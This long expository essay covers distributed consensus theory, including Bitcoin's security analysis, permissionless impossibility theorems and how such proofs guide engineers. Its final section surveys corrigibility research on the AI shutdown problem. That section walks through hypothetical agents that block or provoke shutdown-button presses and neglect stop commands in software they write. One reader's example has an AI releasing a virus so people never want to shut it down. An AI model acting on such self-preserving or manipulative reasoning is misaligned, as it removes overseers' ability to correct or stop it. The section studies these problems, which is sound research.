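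The processes that make blocks are called miners. They work as follows:

1. Customers send their signed payments to the whole network.
2. Each miner collects the payments it has received into a block, leaving out any that spend a coin twice.
3. The miner tries different numbers until the block's hash is low enough, and then sends the block to everyone.
4. The other miners check the block and start looking for one to follow it.

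Two miners may find blocks at almost the same time, one containing the payment to London and the other the payment to Madrid. Every other miner tries to extend the block it received first but keeps the second one. When a miner finds the next block, one chain becomes longer, and everyone switches to it. If that chain contains the London payment, the Madrid payment becomes invalid. The other payments in the abandoned block can go into a later one.

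The word "longest" is slightly inaccurate. Harding notes in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* that the amount of work can vary between blocks, so the software has to compare the work in each chain rather than count blocks. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners have.

Joining under a thousand names gives an attacker no advantage, because the chance of finding the next block depends only on how many hashes the attacker can compute. In the mailing-list discussion *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, Nakamoto wrote that "the credential that establishes someone as real is the ability to supply CPU power."

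John Levine objected that criminals controlled networks of 100,000 hijacked computers and had far more computing power than honest users. Nakamoto replied that the honest miners only needed more computing power than any single attacker. Miners receive new coins for their blocks, so the owner of such a network might earn more by mining than by cheating. The mathematics of the protocol doesn't guarantee that the owner will follow this incentive.

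### How certain a payment becomes

Suppose a customer pays a shop, waits for the goods, and then tries to take the money back. The customer needs a longer chain without that payment, which means redoing the block that contains it and every block after it while the honest miners continue to extend theirs. Let q be the probability that this attacker finds the next block, and p = 1 − q the probability that an honest miner does. If q is less than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind has probability (q/p)ᶻ of ever catching up. If q is at least p, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

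With 10% of the computing power, an attacker who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)⁶, or about one in 531,000. But the attacker can start working in secret as soon as the payment goes out, and may already have some blocks by the time the shop has counted six. Nakamoto models their number as a Poisson variable with mean λ = zq/p, here about 0.67, and averages the chance of catching up over all the possibilities:

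P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), with k running from 0 to z

According to the table in the paper, an attacker with 10% of the computing power (q = 0.1) has about a one in 4,100 chance (P = 0.0002428) of reversing a payment after six blocks (z = 6), which take about an hour. To reduce the risk below one in 1,000, a shop has to wait for 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the power, 24 blocks for 30%, and 340 blocks, or more than two days, for 45%.

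### Which premises changed

| | PBFT | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A fixed list of processes with one vote each | Anyone, with influence in proportion to computing power |
| Limit on faults | At most f of 3f + 1 processes | Honest miners have more than half the computing power |
| Decisions | Final | Less likely to be reversed with every new block |
| Delays | Any delay is safe, though long ones may stop progress | Messages must spread much faster than miners find blocks |

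Nakamoto consensus does not refute the earlier theorems, because it works under different assumptions. FLP concerns deterministic processes that make irrevocable decisions with no limit on delays, whereas miners rely on randomness, never make an irrevocable decision, and need a limit on delays. Conference slides by Pass and colleagues list the impossibility of consistency and of preventing Sybil attacks as known results about open networks, but those results don't assume that participation requires computing power.

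Bitcoin also doesn't contradict the one-third bound, although it can tolerate attackers with almost half the computing power. In the ring proof, a single faulty computer imitates four others, and a computer that had to do proof of work for all four would need four times the computing power. Unlike PBFT, Bitcoin doesn't stay safe under long delays. If a partition splits the miners, both sides keep adding blocks, and the side with less work loses its blocks when the connection returns. In terms of the CAP theorem, Bitcoin stays available and gives up consistency.

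### Did Nakamoto solve the Byzantine generals problem?

In a message of 14 November 2008, Nakamoto called the proof-of-work chain "a solution to the Byzantine Generals' Problem". The message answered James Donald, another member of the mailing list, who had objected that everyone must know that everyone knows the outcome, and so on without end, "as in the Byzantine Generals problem". Donald's condition is actually common knowledge, which is unattainable in the Two Generals problem. Nakamoto described generals who want to break into the king's wi-fi. Any general may announce a time for the attack. Each starts a ten-minute proof of work on the first time he hears, and switches if he receives a longer chain with a different time. After two hours, a chain of 12 proofs shows that most of the generals must have worked on the same plan. The generals become very confident of one another's support,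 but they never get common knowledge.

Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2015), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, found that Nakamoto's scheme "falls short" of Byzantine agreement, which also requires validity. Validity means that if all the honest generals want to attack at dawn, they must settle on dawn. But under Nakamoto's scheme, a traitor with a tenth of the computing power has about one chance in ten of finding the first proof, and the others may then adopt the traitor's time. Nakamoto's generals "don't particularly care" when they attack, so the scheme solves an easier problem than the Byzantine Generals' Problem named in the message.

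Garay and colleagues offer a repair for the case where miners must choose between 0 and 1. Every miner puts its own preference in the blocks it finds. When the chain is long enough, everyone drops the last few blocks and takes the majority value of the rest. This works if the attacker has less than a third of the computing power. The limit is a third rather than half because an attacker can hold back blocks and publish each at the right moment to displace an honest one. An attacker with a third of the power finds, on average, one block for every two honest ones. If each of its blocks displaces an honest one, half the remaining blocks are the attacker's. A more complicated version, in which the preferences themselves carry proofs of work, tolerates any attacker with less than half the power.

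Garay and colleagues proved that honest miners' chains agree once the last few blocks are ignored, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of blocks ignored. Nakamoto had considered only an attacker who races the honest miners, but this proof also covers one who divides them by sending them different blocks. It assumes that the number of participants is fixed and that messages arrive by the next round, and an honest majority is enough only if miners rarely find a block within one round. The 2020 version of *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* extends the analysis to message delays whose limit the miners don't know.

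### When messages are slow

If 90 honest miners each have 1% of the computing power and an attacker has 10%, the honest miners together find blocks nine times as fast as the attacker. But if the attacker can stop them from receiving one another's blocks, each extends a separate chain at a tenth of the attacker's speed. The attacker can then release a longer chain at any time, and all the honest miners will switch to it. Pass and colleagues proved that Bitcoin therefore cannot stay consistent if message delays have no limit, even if the attacker has only a small share of the computing power.

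In ordinary synchronous protocols, processes can handle a known maximum delay Δ by waiting that long before responding. This fails with proof of work because the attacker keeps computing while the honest miners wait. Pass and colleagues instead looked for moments when the honest miners' chains must converge. Suppose no honest miner finds a block for a time Δ, then exactly one does, and then none does for another Δ. During the first pause, all earlier blocks arrive, so the honest miners' chains all have the same length. The new block makes one chain longer, and during the second pause the other honest miners receive it and switch to that chain. The attacker can prevent this only by using up a block of its own.

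Let α be the probability that some honest miner finds a block in one time step, and β the average number of blocks the attacker finds in a step. Consistency holds, except with exponentially small probability, if for some δ > 0

α(1 − (2Δ + 2)α) ≥ (1 + δ)β

The factor in brackets is roughly the share of honest blocks with no other honest block mined shortly before or after them. With a block every ten minutes and delays of up to ten seconds, it is about 98%, and Pass and colleagues calculate that Bitcoin tolerates an attacker with up to 49.57% of the computing power. Their best attack works above 49.79%, so the result can't be improved much. With delays of a minute, the proof covers attackers with up to 47.2%.

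The miners therefore don't need to know exactly how many of them there are, only a rough upper limit. If the target is too easy for the number of miners, blocks come too fast for the network and the guarantee fails.

### New impossibility theorems for open membership

Once theorists had defined open membership precisely, they could prove limits on what protocols can do under it. In *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden showed that no deterministic protocol can solve Byzantine agreement when anyone may join, even if messages arrive on time. They later proved a result closer to FLP, that every such protocol has a run that never ends, even if the faulty participants have only a tiny share of the resources and do nothing worse than crash or delay messages.

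Their second result in 2021 was that no proof-of-work protocol can guarantee agreement under partial synchrony, even if it uses randomness. To find out which feature of open membership causes this, *Permissionless Consensus* distinguishes four settings:

| Setting | What the protocol knows about current participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing | Bitcoin |
| Dynamically available | They are on a changing list, but some on the list may be inactive | Ouroboros |
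| Quasi-permissionless | All honest members of a changing list are active | Algorand |
| Permissioned | They are the members of a list fixed at the start | Tendermint |

The two middle examples use proof of stake, in which each participant's influence is proportional to the currency they have locked up, and these deposits provide the list.

In the second setting, no protocol can solve Byzantine agreement with high probability under partial synchrony, even if nobody is faulty. Suppose half the participants are in London and half in Madrid, and the Londoners receive nothing from Madrid. The participants in Madrid may have switched off their computers, as the rules allow. The Londoners must then continue without them, or the system would stop whenever enough people left. But messages between the cities may only be late. Neither group can tell the difference, so both continue alone and can decide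 differently. In the third setting, honest members don't leave, so a protocol can treat the silence as a delay and wait. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that agreement is possible there if Byzantine participants always have less than a third of the stake.

A system must therefore choose between continuing when many participants leave and making decisions that survive a partition. The same uncertainty limits speed in the second setting, where no protocol can remain safe and live while confirming payments at the network's actual speed, because it must allow time for messages from participants who may have left.

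Some designers hope to deter attacks by confiscating the attacker's deposit. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) proves that this also fails in the second setting if the attacker may have up to half the resources. In any live protocol, an attacker strong enough to cause a disagreement can also avoid being punished more than honest participants.

### Ethereum's two ledgers

Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, uses two protocols so that its users can choose between these guarantees. *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2020) calls the conflict between them the availability-finality dilemma and attributes it to the CAP theorem. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's theorem describes the conflict more precisely because it covers participants who may leave, whereas Gilbert and Lynch's proof of the CAP theorem covers only a register in which every working copy must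 answer.

Like Solana, Ethereum relies on validators who have deposited some of its currency as stake. Its LMD GHOST protocol determines which chain they should extend and continues with whichever validators are active. A second protocol, Casper FFG, makes older blocks final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for them. These final blocks should always form the beginning of the chain that LMD GHOST selects. In a partition, Casper may stop finalizing blocks while that chain keeps growing, then catch up when the network recovers.

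*SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols, distinguishes aggressive clients, which trust the longer chain, from conservative ones, which trust only the finalized part. A café might be aggressive, since it would lose only the price of a coffee if a payment were reversed, while a car dealer would wait for finality. The theorem still applies to both, because the café has no protection against a partition and the dealer may have to wait until the partition ends.

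Ethereum briefly stopped finalizing transactions in May 2023, according to a CoinDesk report cited in a revised version of *Goldfish* (2022), a paper on attacks on Ethereum. With a single PBFT-style protocol, a loss of finality stops all new payments. Ethereum's design lets payments continue without finality, so the café can keep selling coffee while the dealer waits for transactions to be finalized.

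The combination, called Gasper, is harder to get right than this description suggests. When it was still only the candidate for Ethereum's new system, Neu and colleagues published an attack on it that works even when messages arrive on time. They proposed a design, which they proved secure, that keeps the two protocols more separate. One protocol produces the growing chain, and a Byzantine agreement protocol takes snapshots of it and makes them final.

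### What Nakamoto took from theory

The 2008 paper cites eight works: four on timestamping documents, one on an earlier proposal for digital money, one on Hashcash, one on cryptography, and a probability textbook. None is about consensus. Nakamoto mentioned the Byzantine generals in the mailing-list discussion only after Donald had brought them up. Nakamoto may still have read the theory, but described writing the code before the paper to make sure that every problem had a solution, which suggests that the design came from programming rather than from the theory.

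Theorists had come close to this kind of agreement before Bitcoin. Garay and colleagues point out that Okun had proved that deterministic protocols can't achieve agreement among anonymous processes, and had adapted Ben-Or's coin flips to the task. Aspnes and colleagues had suggested using proofs of work to hand out identities in proportion to computing power, then running a standard agreement protocol. Bitcoin lets participants come and go during the protocol, which neither earlier approach allowed.

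Donald also noticed that Nakamoto's design depended on an unstated limit on delays. If miners found blocks faster than news of them could spread, the chains would diverge and nobody would know which was winning. "You need to make these restrictions explicit," he wrote. Nakamoto answered that the interval between blocks would "probably be 10 minutes" and might have to be longer if messages were slow, since miners would otherwise waste effort on obsolete blocks. Nakamoto presented the limit as a matter of efficiency, but the later proofs showed that safety depends on it too.

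Theory came too late to help design Bitcoin, but it was useful to people who wanted to change it. Garay and colleagues note that several later currencies shortened the interval between blocks, in some cases to a minute, to confirm payments sooner. The formula in Nakamoto's paper ignores delays, so it can't be used to calculate how shorter intervals affect security. Under Pass and colleagues' condition, with one-minute blocks and ten-second delays, the proof covers attackers with up to about 45% of the computing power, down from just under 50%.

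## How impossibility proofs guide engineers, and when they do not

An impossibility theorem guides engineering if it leads designers to choose differently, such as by abandoning a plan, promising less or building something else. A citation is weak evidence of this, because a designer can also cite a theorem that didn't affect the design. Theorists worked out how Bitcoin depends on message delays only after people were using it, so their theorems could help the designers of later systems but not Bitcoin's inventor.

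"What good are impossibility results, anyway?" Lynch asked in her 1989 survey, since they don't let computers do anything new. She answered that they show people when to stop trying to invent or improve an algorithm. They also make developers clarify what their systems do, make theorists state their assumptions, and prompt work on ways around the limit. They lead to formal models useful for specifying and checking software, and they help people understand a field.

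Impossibility proofs can end a futile search, make designers state a weaker claim exactly, and show them a premise they can relax. As the earlier sections show, they can also explain afterwards why an existing design works.

### Ending a futile search

According to The Paper Trail, FLP settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years. Only a proof can reliably settle such a dispute. Lynch reports that her own intuition about whether a task is possible has been wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues therefore alternate between working on an algorithm and working on an impossibility proof, switching whenever they get stuck. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm for the task, which is how she and Fischer found that Byzantine agreement needs f + 1 rounds.

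Failed attempts to prove a task impossible can also lead to an algorithm. Lynch's group expected fair mutual exclusion to need about n values, but its attempts to prove this led to an algorithm with half as many. The group had already proved that at least n/2 are necessary if processes don't remember their earlier turns. Lynch calls the algorithm a counterexample algorithm, because its only purpose is to refute a conjecture.

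Even a valid proof seldom stops an engineering project. Lynch thinks most developers who learn that their goal is impossible will keep trying. She doesn't consider this obstinate, because their goals are flexible and they may settle for a system that works with high enough probability. A proof is more likely to stop engineers when it shows that an existing algorithm can't be improved. The engineers at Digital who asked Lamport for a fast mutual exclusion algorithm added a test-and-set instruction to their machine once they knew that the best algorithm without one was too slow.

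### Stating the weaker claim

Lynch's work with Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete on unreliable links shows how precise such a claim may have to be. A link between two computers loses some packets, so the sender repeats a packet until it gets an acknowledgement. Each packet has a header, a label that helps the receiver tell a new message from a repeated one. The three proved that no protocol can guarantee reliable delivery over such a link if a crash can erase a computer's memory. They also proved that a protocol can't guarantee delivery if it has a fixed supply of headers and needs only a limited number of packets for any message when all goes well.

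In the proof, a link keeps the packets it appears to lose. The sender has to resend them because the protocol must tolerate losses. Once the link holds enough packets with the right headers, it delivers them, and the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent.

Network engineers found these results natural, almost folk wisdom. But Lynch doubted that an engineer would have thought to mention the limit on packets in the good case, and she and her colleagues had regarded it as a technicality. They were trying to prove the theorem without the limit when they learned that Hagit Attiya and three colleagues had found an algorithm that works with a fixed supply of headers. The algorithm uses more and more packets for each successive message, so the network keeps getting slower. It is impractical, but it showed that the folk wisdom, as engineers would probably have stated it, was false.

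### Choosing a premise to relax

Each premise of a theorem is a possible place to change the design. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares the premises to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination doesn't open the lock, so a designer can try changing a premise. The paper is by philosophers of physics, but its main example is a decision by the US Forest Service. In the mid-1990s, the agency had to choose a plan for part of the Shoshone National Forest, where an oil company, local industries and government units had different preferences. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings.

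The Forest Service had to prepare an environmental impact statement, which put the plans in a natural order, so it didn't need a method that works for every possible set of preferences. If everyone's preferences follow such an order and the number of voters is odd, some plan beats every other in a majority vote. The office also wanted only a plan that people would accept as fair and not challenge, which may not require the complete and consistent ranking in Arrow's theorem. Freeborn and colleagues don't claim that the officials studied the theorem, so the example shows how a premise can be relaxed, not that the theorem led anyone to relax it.

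In distributed computing, approximate agreement began with this kind of question. In *The Essential Nancy Lynch*, Brooker puts it as how close processes can get if FLP rules out exact agreement. They can get as close as they like and are still guaranteed to terminate. Suppose three computers have airspeed readings of 250, 254 and 258 knots, and one may crash. In each round, every computer sends its value to the others, waits for one other value and averages it with its own. Any two computers use at least one value in common, so their averages differ by at most half the previous spread. After three rounds, the readings are within one knot of each other. The bank can't use this method, because there is no halfway point between "London first" and "Madrid first".

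An impossibility proof may also assume that an algorithm has a particular structure. With ten processes, one of them Byzantine, three rounds of simple averaging can reduce the spread of values to about a thousandth of its original size, and Lynch reports a proof that no algorithm that treats each round separately can do better. The known limit for algorithms in general was weaker, at 1/27,000 of the original spread. Fekete showed that this gap was worth exploring with an algorithm that uses information from earlier rounds to identify and ignore faulty processes.

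The table compares the main theorems with designs that avoid them.

| Theorem | Premise relaxed | Resulting design | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLP | Processes can't toss coins | Ben-Or's protocol | Theorem |
| FLP | Delays never have a limit | Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's protocol | Theorem |
| FLP | Processes have no information about crashes | Failure detectors | Theorem |
| FLP | All decisions must be identical | Approximate agreement | Theorem |
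| FLP | Every run must reach a decision | Paxos and Viewstamped Replication | Theorem, but neither design started from it |
| Agreement takes f + 1 rounds | No chance of error | Feldman and Micali's randomized agreement | Theorem |
| One-third bound | A faulty process can contradict itself unnoticed | MinBFT's trusted counter | Theorem |
| No agreement if one computer can join under many names | Extra names cost nothing | Bitcoin | Theorem, but Nakamoto's paper doesn't cite it |
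| CAP | Every read returns the latest write | Web services that answer from old copies | Design |
| Herlihy's hierarchy | Processes have only weak instructions | Compare-and-swap | Design |

The theorem came before the design in eight of the ten rows, but this count overstates the theorems' influence. The most widely used designs in the table are Paxos, Bitcoin, compare-and-swap and the web services, and each either preceded its theorem or started from something else. The designs that came directly from a theorem are mostly the work of theorists, and engineers seldom run them as published.

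Some of those ideas reached engineers later. Cloudflare's Meerkat, still in trials in 2026, uses random choices for the same reason as Ben-Or's protocol. PBFT is probably the best example of a theorem guiding a practical system. Castro and Liskov cited impossibility proofs to justify both its number of replicas and its reliance on timing for liveness. PBFT isn't in the table because it accepts the one-third bound instead of avoiding it.

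A theorem could help people who wanted to change a design, even if the design didn't start from the theorem. For example, FLP can save an engineer who dislikes the timeouts in Paxos from searching for a deterministic protocol that always finishes without them.

### How much credit theorists claim

Michael Fischer, who co-wrote FLP, and Michael Merritt, who worked with him and Lynch on the ring proof, reviewed two decades of the theory in 2003. They found a disconnect between theory and practice but still counted impossibility results among the theory's most important contributions. They said that theory influences an implementation without contributing directly to the solution. Their restraint is more convincing because they had reason to claim more for theorems they had helped to prove.

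The 2007 prize citation for Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's paper, which Microsoft quotes at length, claims more. It describes two principles: a system can stay safe at all times, and it can make progress when conditions are stable. It calls these the pillars of every fault-tolerant system of the previous two decades, including the storage systems Petal and Frangipani. Both systems follow these principles, but Thekkath, who helped build them, recalls that his team took its protocol from Lamport after a colleague mentioned it. The citation therefore shows that the theory describes these systems well, but it doesn't show that their builders would have designed them differently without it.

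A theorem can also have little effect because few designers hear of it. In 1986, Brian Coan, Brian Oki and Elliot Kolodner published simple proofs of limits on the transactions that a database can carry out while its network is partitioned. Lynch knew of no other impossibility result about databases with many simultaneous users, and thought the area promising. Database designers began to discuss the general trade-off widely only after Brewer presented it in a talk in 2000, as a slogan without a proof.

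### Borrill's challenge

In *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, Borrill (2026) argues that engineers have taken the theorems too seriously. He complains that textbooks present FLP, the Two Generals and CAP as limits of nature, like the speed of light. In his view, they result from a design choice he calls "forward-in-time-only" information flow, in which one computer sends a one-way message that may not arrive. He proposes replacing messages with bilateral transactions, which either complete at both ends or leave both ends unchanged. A companion paper, *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), makes the same argument, which it describes in a footnote as "a strong claim."

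Borrill accepts that all the theorems are valid but calls them "conditional". This part of his claim is uncontroversial, because every impossibility theorem is conditional, and the people who proved these ones wrote down the conditions. In a passage that Brooker quotes, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson say that their own theorem can be avoided by assuming more about the system or tolerating fewer kinds of failure. Borrill's criticism applies to people who repeat the results without their premises.

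Philosophers of physics have made a similar point about Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly distant measurements can be correlated if each depends only on local causes. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that such results constrain a kind of description, and rule something out only with further premises. On his account, some of them lose their force when we ask what classical devices we can build to imitate quantum statistics.

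Bilateral transactions would avoid the FLP impossibility result, because its model has no step in which two processes change state together. Suppose any two working cities can always eventually complete such a transaction. The first two cities to do so settle which withdrawal came first, and the third learns the result from its next transaction with either of them. If any one city crashes, the other two can still finish.

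But engineers have to build the transaction over a link between two cities that may break at any moment. Requiring that both ends complete or neither does is then the same as requiring that both generals attack or neither does. The chain argument about the generals rules this out if the two ends must decide within a fixed time. Without a time limit, one end may wait forever to learn whether the transaction happened. In Borrill's proposed network, Open Atomic Ethernet, every frame also acknowledges earlier frames, but whoever sends the last frame before a break still can't tell whether it arrived. Borrill points out that the basic equations of physics work in both directions of time, but he doesn't explain how this would get a signal across a broken cable.

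His answer to CAP gives up one of the theorem's two guarantees. He says that during a partition, a write between the two sides doesn't happen, so both sides keep their old data and remain consistent. A customer in London who wants to withdraw 80 must then wait or be turned away, which Gilbert and Lynch would call a loss of availability. A bank can already make the same choice with ordinary messages.

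One-way messages are also not the single hidden cause of these results. Ben-Or, Dwork and colleagues, and Chandra and Toueg all got around FLP while keeping one-way messages. Borrill's account of Herlihy's hierarchy, in which strong instructions are bilateral and weak ones aren't, has a similar problem. He counts compare-and-swap as bilateral because it connects a location's old value with its new one in a single step. Test-and-set does that too, but it can't solve consensus for three processes. Bilateral transactions are best understood as another way engineers might escape an impossibility result, and Borrill, whose colleagues at DÆDÆLUS are working on the design of Open Atomic Ethernet, has yet to show that anyone can do it this way.

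### When a theorem is productive

A theorem is productive if it leads designers to something better than they would otherwise have built. The record suggests five conditions for this, each of which can be tested:

1. **Designers can check the premises against a real system.** Give several engineers the theorem and a description of a system, and see whether they agree on which premises hold. FLP does fairly well, because an engineer can find out whether processes have clocks or random numbers. The CAP slogan does badly, because people use "available" in several different ways.
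2. **Changing a premise makes the task possible.** The test is whether someone has proved it with a working algorithm, as Ben-Or and others did for FLP. This also exposes theorems that hold for trivial reasons. Lynch warns that it is easy to demand too much by accident, for example that a system keep granting a resource even if users never return it.
3. **Designers can obtain the changed premise at a price they can pay.** Random numbers are cheap, and a fourth flight computer is expensive but available. Borrill's transaction doesn't yet meet this condition.
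4. **The weaker guarantee still serves the original purpose.** Approximate agreement is enough for airspeeds but useless for the order of withdrawals. Theorists have to simplify a problem before they can prove anything about it, so the goal they rule out may differ from what the user needs.
5. **The theorem reaches designers while they can still change their plans.** The evidence would be a document from the time, or a designer's own account, that names the alternative they gave up. PBFT comes close, since its published design explains both choices by theorems. Compare-and-swap fails, because IBM was selling it before the theorem existed.

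Theorists can judge the first four conditions once they have a theorem and some algorithms for neighboring problems, but they need the historical record to judge the fifth. The conditions are based on a few famous cases, most of them described by people who took part in them. A theorem that met all five conditions but did not affect what anyone built would count against them, as would a design that clearly owed its success to a theorem that failed several.

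## Impossibility theorems about shutdownable and corrigible agents

In AI research, an agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that shuts down when its overseers press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. As with consensus, any two of these requirements are easy to satisfy together. An agent that does nothing satisfies the first two. An agent that ignores the button can be competent and has no reason to interfere with it. An agent with a hard-wired off button can be competent and will shut down when someone presses the button, but it may try to stop them.

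*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that is easy to shut down because it doesn't know that it can be shut down. (Here, an agent "knows" or "prefers" something if it acts as if it did.) The problem begins with agents that know about the shutdown button and can influence whether it is pressed.

Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. It has found 4 and will have found 10 by tomorrow if it keeps running. It has three options tonight, which differ only in how likely someone is to press the button:

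| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent: try to stop the press | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leave: do nothing about the button | 30% | 8.2 |
| Cause: try to bring about the press | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts chooses Prevent. It does so even if it places no value on survival, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the agent is running. Thornley calls a situation like this a shutdown-influencing state. It is a good test for the theorems below because only the agent's preference about shutdown can explain its choice.

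### What Soares and colleagues asked for

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, the agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair or report broken safety measures. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it creates new agents or rewrites itself.

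They studied shutdown as a small model of the whole problem. They looked for a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes whose expected value the agent maximizes, that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
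5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They did not think adding a penalty for deception was promising. The agent would still gain by misleading people, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Their simplest attempt gives the agent a fixed score for shutting down after a press and its normal score otherwise. For the fact-finding agent, the normal score is 10, and the results depend on the score for shutdown:

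| Score for shutdown | Prevent | Leave | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| 15 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 14.5 | Cause |

Soares and colleagues proved that an agent will even accept a loss to manipulate the button if the score for shutdown is low or high enough. With a score of 4, the agent would still choose Prevent if it had to lose one of its ten facts to do so, since it would expect 8.5 instead of 8.2. With a high score, an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that this second danger is not so serious, because an agent that wants to be shut down and escapes human control would switch itself off. On this view, the third requirement may be a mistake.

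A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique proposed by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the score automatically. Let U_N be the normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action a, then learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If there was no press, its score is U_N. If there was, its score is U_S + f(a), where

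f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction f makes the two cases equally good in expectation. In the test, the agent has no preference among the three actions. It still shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does afterward.

But with this correction, the agent's expected score is always E[U_N | no press, a]. Until it learns whether the button has been pressed, it therefore acts like an agent that is certain nobody will press the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will not use even a second of computing time to make the machinery stop on command, so it fails the fourth requirement.

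It also has an incentive to press the button after bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10. It will therefore build the arm, which violates the third requirement. It would also remove an existing arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates the second.

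Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. The neglect of other machines seemed harder to fix, because it follows from the way the correction works. They suspected but didn't prove that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five requirements. Their theorems concern particular utility functions, so the paper left open whether the requirements are impossible to meet together.

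### Indifference and sensible bets

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button also makes terrible bets. If its goal is to have many paperclips, it will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if there is no press and destroys a million if there is, however likely the press may be. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proves that this is not just a defect of the 2015 design. Its premises are:

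1. **Sane pure bets.** If two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
2. **Weak indifference.** If action A has a higher expected utility than action B in the cases where shutdown occurs, and also in the cases where it doesn't, the agent prefers A. It ignores how the two actions affect the chance of shutdown.
3. **No circular preferences.** The agent never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or goes round any longer circle of this kind.

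No agent can satisfy all three in every possible decision. The post's example is a bet on a war between two countries, but a reader suggested turning it into a choice about shutdown. Suppose an agent can act in a way that looks dangerous, with a 90% chance of being shut down, or in a way that looks safe, with a 10% chance. It can also bet on whether it will be shut down, and a winning bet serves its goal even after shutdown. A correct bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely outcome carries a fee of 0.1.

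| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if it keeps running | Utility if it shuts down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look dangerous, bet on running | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B: look dangerous, bet on shutdown | 90% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C: look safe, bet on shutdown | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D: look safe, bet on running | 10% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

A and B lead to the same chance of shutdown, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer B to A. C is better than B in both middle columns, so weak indifference requires it to prefer C to B. Sane pure bets then requires it to prefer D to C, and weak indifference requires it to prefer A to D, so its preferences form a cycle.

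The result depends mostly on weak indifference. This condition forces the agent to choose C over B, although B has eight times the expected utility, because the difference in expected utility comes entirely from the chance of shutdown. The post derives the condition, which may look too strong, from a more natural one. Suppose an agent is indifferent whenever two actions differ only in the chance of shutdown, as in the test with the fact-finding agent. If action X is better than Y both with and without shutdown, consider a third action, Z, with X's utilities and Y's chance of shutdown. The agent prefers Z to Y, because Z has the same chance of shutdown and a better outcome either way, and it is indifferent between Z and X. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer X to Y, as weak indifference requires. An agent that passes the test through indifference in every such case must therefore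 make some bad bets or have inconsistent preferences.

This is a genuine impossibility result because it covers agents of every design. It is closer to Arrow's theorem than to FLP, because it shows that a list of requirements is inconsistent and assumes nothing about how the agent computes. The result leaves open whether the shutdown problem can be solved, and the post recommends looking for agents that violate one of the conditions in limited and harmless ways.

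Readers challenged both conditions. One imagined an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent. It could carry out careful studies or release a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. The reader concluded that the condition is wrong, because an agent should consider how it keeps the chance of shutdown low. Another reader thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to, rather than be indifferent. A reply pointed out that such an agent would have a reason to influence what its users want, which it might do by being helpful or by only seeming helpful.

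### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, even if it has no utility function over all outcomes. An option may be a lottery, meaning a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Used in theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available | 1, 2, 3 |
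| Transitivity | If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and chooses accordingly | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button | 1 |
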